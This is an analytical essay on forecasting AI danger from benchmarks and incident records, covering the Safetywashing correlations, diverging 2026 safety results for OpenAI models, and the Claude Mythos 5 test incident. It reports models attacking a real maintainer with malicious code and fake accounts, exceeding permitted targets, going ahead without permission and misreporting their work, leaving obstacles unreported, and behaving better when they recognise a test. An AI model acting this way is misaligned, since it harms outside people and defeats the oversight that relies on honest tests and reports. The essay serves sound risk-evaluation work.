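A result from mid-2025 can also go out of date quickly. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes experiments in which people with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 still found the harder hacking-competition problems very difficult. Users without any cyber expertise can now solve all of these problems with AI agents, which do much of the work themselves. Biology may change more slowly, because a person still has to handle the cells. The novice trial measured AI's effect only once, so it cannot show a trend.

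Even a clear trend would not establish when a model becomes too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI's 2023 condition for a "high" biological risk rating included the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance", which does not specify how much improvement is meaningful. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on an amount either. Two evaluators could therefore accept their 1.4-fold estimate and still disagree about whether a model had crossed such a threshold.

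### Whether a graph can show where danger begins

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think trend lines can't answer the most important question. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that a line that has been steady for many years will often continue for another year or two. But they say nobody knows how high the line must go before an AI could kill everyone. They compare this to predicting how well a model will play chess from its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. In their view, the only way to find out is to run the AI.

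This is a strong objection to forecasting danger from a general index alone. Forecasters could instead measure the hazard directly and extend that trend, as the AI Security Institute does with cyber time horizons. People would still have to decide what level is dangerous, but they could base that decision on the harm an attack would cause and how well defenders could respond. The work on hints also suggests researchers can sometimes predict a particular skill before models have it.

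The reply works best for hazards that researchers can test safely in stages. Researchers cannot safely test whether an AI could kill everyone, so they have to measure abilities that might contribute to it. For example, the institute tests whether models could copy themselves to other computers without permission. On 11 simplified tasks, the success rate rose from under 5% for the best model in early 2023 to over 60% for two models by summer 2025. The models were better at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at later ones. If a model had to pass four stages in a row to copy itself, with a 60% chance at each, it would succeed only 13% of the time. Such tests can show that a hazard is growing, but when it becomes serious may depend on the hardest stage.

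A general index adds most to a direct measurement when that measurement is poor. Suppose the index predicts a model's cyber time horizon to within a factor of 4, and a direct test measures it to within a factor of 2. If their errors are independent, the best weighted average gives the index 20% of the weight and reduces the typical error from the direct test's factor of 2 to 1.9. Now suppose the model solves nearly every task, so the direct test is accurate only to within a factor of 8. The index then gets 69% of the weight, and the typical error falls from a factor of 8 to 3.2.

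A general index can also give early information about a model that nobody has tested for a particular hazard, but only if researchers know how the index relates to that hazard. For cybersecurity, they have several years of measurements to compare with the index. General scores have risen a great deal since Hong and colleagues ran their trial, which is a good reason to repeat it. But a single trial can't show how much a further rise in scores would change what a novice can do in a laboratory.

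## Safety trends and the record without a catastrophe

As AI models become more capable, they score better on many safety tests, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Some people cite one or both of these facts to forecast that AI will be safe. The first argument depends on what the tests measure, and the second on how much a short record without a catastrophe can show.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

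In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. The title is their word for presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score. They took the models' results on 12 general tests, such as MMLU, and rescaled each test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then calculated a weighted sum for each model:

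capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ... + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a rescaled result and each w is a weight. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the weights that spread the models' scores out as much as possible. The resulting score accounted for 71% of the variation in the test results.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher meant safer. The correlation between two rankings ranges from −100% if they are opposite to 100% if they are identical.

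| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite manipulation | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
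| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the general tests had an average correlation of 68% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Ren and colleagues cautiously suggest that tests of moral knowledge measure capability, while tests of propensity (what a model tends to do when it has the choice) may measure something else.

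How a test is scored can matter as much as its subject. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a 96% correlation with accuracy, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. A measure of only calibration error had a 20% correlation with accuracy.

Some of the weaker correlations may be due to chance. With 26 models, a correlation has to exceed about 39% in either direction to be statistically significant, so the results for Discrim-Eval and Human Jailbreaks are consistent with no relationship. The 95% interval for MACHIAVELLI runs from about −74% to −14%. The study also compared models available at one time, so it did not measure a trend across generations.

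If a benchmark measures a real safety property, a close correlation with capability is good news, because more capable models will probably have more of that property. In 2024, it was reasonable to forecast that later models would repeat fewer misconceptions. But the same reasoning supported forecasts that they would flatter users more and know more about weapons. An average of all eight benchmarks would hide this, just as the State of the Future Index can hide the loss of forests. The 2025 MASK benchmark, by some of the same researchers, measured honesty separately from accuracy, and larger models turned out to be more accurate but no more honest.

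### Safety indicators that moved apart in 2026

In 2026, two tests of whether a model stays within its permitted limits gave opposite results for the same model. OpenAI built one after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This test gives a model a very difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the targets it is allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. In September, however, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

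Both results can be correct, because the tests use different situations. OpenAI may also have trained the model to avoid the kind of failure seen in the Hugging Face incident, which would improve results on a test based on that incident more than on other tests. A forecaster who saw only one of the two tests would have been confident about the direction of the trend but might have been wrong.

In November, OpenAI also reported mixed results for its next models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes further results from the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the models.

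| Indicator | Change from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most alignment tests | Little change |
| Improper actions in simulated workplace tasks | Fewer |
| Failure to report obstacles, such as a missing file | More frequent in two tests |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Lower, partly corrected before release |
| Signs that the model recognises tests | More (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | Less reliable in some tests (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

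Fewer improper actions do not make up for less complete reports, because a user who doesn't know that a file was missing may rely on work that is wrong. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve, and so reads the unchanged scores as a sign that safety is falling behind.

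Developers may also have to trade safety against other qualities. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI cancelled the model's October release because the model sometimes went ahead without permission and misreported what it had done. The company had to balance making the model more persistent on hard tasks against keeping it within its limits. Holding the model back was a sensible precaution, but it means a chart of released models omits one of the worse results.

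The total number of harmful incidents can also rise while the rate of misbehaviour falls. Suppose agents do a million tasks a year and cause harm in one of every 1,000. If the rate falls to one in 10,000 while the number of tasks rises to 20 million, harmful incidents double from 1,000 to 2,000. More capable agents may also do more damage in each incident.

### When models recognise a test

During an AI Security Institute test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside the test. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The institute had allowed internet access and turned off the usual cyber safeguards. It says that no real-world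 harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for the institute in a simulation with no internet access. They started from the model's summary of its own work, just before it submitted the code, and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the summary also told it explicitly not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

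When researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it often answered that attacking would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in situations where they gave that answer, although for some of them the gap between answers and actions depended on the wording of the question. A high score on a test of moral knowledge, such as ETHICS, is therefore weak evidence of how a model will act during a long task.

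Newer Claude models did better, and Claude Opus 5.5 produced no attacks. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's own replay, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. But newer Claude models also more often produced text suggesting that someone might be testing their alignment, and models that did this generally did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of Opus 5.5's improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement comes from better training.

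Awareness of testing can produce a trend by itself. If a model recognises a fraction a of its tests, then

measured rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 10% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 18%. If a later model behaves the same way but recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate is 2%. The measured rate has fallen ninefold, but both models misbehave equally often when they don't recognise a test.

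A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that thinks nobody can be hurt may behave worse than it would in real use. Mythos 5 often claimed, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated, and used this to justify continuing. Believing that a target is fake can therefore have the opposite effect from believing that someone is grading the model's conduct. Without knowing how common each belief is, an analyst cannot tell whether a test overstates or understates the danger.

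Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the comparison. They still advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in simulations seriously, partly because some models say they are in a simulation even during real use.

### Low risk because of limited ability

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that the report's methods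 would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

The reason for the low risk matters for a forecast. As a simplification, a catastrophe of this kind requires three things:

risk = chance the model is able × chance it tries × chance safeguards fail

If the chances are 1%, 10% and 20%, the risk is 0.02%. If the chance that the model is able rises from 1% to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 1%, 50 times as high. The earlier record would have given almost no warning of this. When the model has only a 1% chance of being able, a clean record is very likely whether the chance that it would try is 10% or 90%, so the record is weak evidence about which figure is right.

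Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on this kind of record. It claims that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. Its stated limitations include the possibility that abilities and propensities change suddenly with scale, and that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

In 2025, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low and argued that this would also hold for future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The company has since raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible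 that the July models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research. If limited ability is the main protection, the faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic is a reason to expect that protection to weaken.

### What a record of zero events can show

Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance p in each of n independent trials. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

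1. Set (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the record for widely used chatbots is about four years long. The table treats each year as one trial.

| Years without a catastrophe | Bound from 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 53% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
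| 300 | 1% | 1% |

The approximation is poor for four years, but even the exact bound allows an annual risk as high as 53%. The record cannot rule out any risk below that figure, which is a limit and not an estimate. A 5% annual risk would produce four years without a catastrophe 81% of the time, and a 0.1% risk would do so 99.6% of the time. The record therefore favours the lower risk only slightly, so believing it requires other reasons.

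Counting uses instead of years does not lower the bound on expected catastrophes. A trillion uses without a catastrophe would give an upper bound of three in a trillion for each use, which allows three expected catastrophes over the next trillion uses. The bound for a future as long as the past is always about three expected events, however finely an analyst divides the past. Uses of the same model are also not independent, since every copy has the same flaws.

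A more serious problem is that AI systems change each year, while the rule assumes that p stays the same. If the annual chances are small but differ, a clean record only limits their sum to about 3. Suppose the risk was 0.001% in the first year and rose tenfold each year, reaching 1% in the fourth. The chance of a clean record over those four years would be 98.9%, and the risk in the fifth year would be 10%. If each year's models are different enough to count as a new system, only one year of the record is relevant, and the upper bound on p is 95%.

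Near misses provide more information than the absence of harm. According to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026), the AI Security Institute examined 122 runs across seven models after the July incident. A record that counted only real-world harm would show zero events in 122 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 2.5% per run. But Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. That rate applies only to a test with safeguards off, but it is evidence about the model's propensity for unsanctioned actions, which a count of harms would miss.

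Including other technologies also lengthens the record. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* uses past alarms about nuclear power and the environment to argue that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. Suppose 100 earlier technologies had caused similar fears and none had led to a global catastrophe. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 3% for the next one, if AI is typical of the group. The two sides disagree about whether it is, and 3% would still be a serious risk. The essay's advice to examine the paths to disaster is more useful than its comparison with past alarms.

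### The long peace

Researchers have debated a similar inference about war for more than a decade, with far more data. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined over centuries. Part of his evidence is the "long peace" since 1945, in which the great powers have largely avoided fighting one another directly. He attributes the decline to causes such as trade, democracy and changing attitudes to war. He says another world war has become less likely, not that it is impossible.

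In 2018, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether the long peace could be due to chance. He used data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, in which a new war began about every two years. The sizes of the larger wars followed a power law, in which wars at least ten times as deadly were about 30% as common. In this pattern, very large wars are rare but account for most of the deaths, so long quiet periods are normal. Clauset simulated many histories in which the risk of war never changed, and periods like the long peace were not unusual. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically distinct trend.

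The rule for zero events gives a similar answer. There were two world wars between 1823 and 1945, an average of one every 61 years. At that rate, the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 would pass without another one about 26% of the time. The chance falls to 5% only 3 × 61 = 183 years after 1945, which is 102 years from now. The close agreement is partly luck, because two wars in that period are consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from one every 17 years to one every 500.

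Clauset's result does not show that the risk of war is unchanged, because a test that needs more than a century of further peace to detect a change will miss many real improvements. He accepts that his finding does not refute the proposed causes. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2020) examined the whole distribution of battle deaths, not just the largest wars, and found evidence of a shift towards less deadly wars some years after 1945. But the political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that wars have become no less likely to escalate once they begin. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 added another large war to the record, though not one fought directly between great powers.

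If eight decades of peace, compared with more than a century of earlier wars, are not enough data to settle this dispute, four years without an AI catastrophe can settle very little. The argument about causes is also weaker for AI. Pinker can point to trade and democracy, which may continue to discourage war. But METR judged that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models had limited ability, which developers are working to increase.
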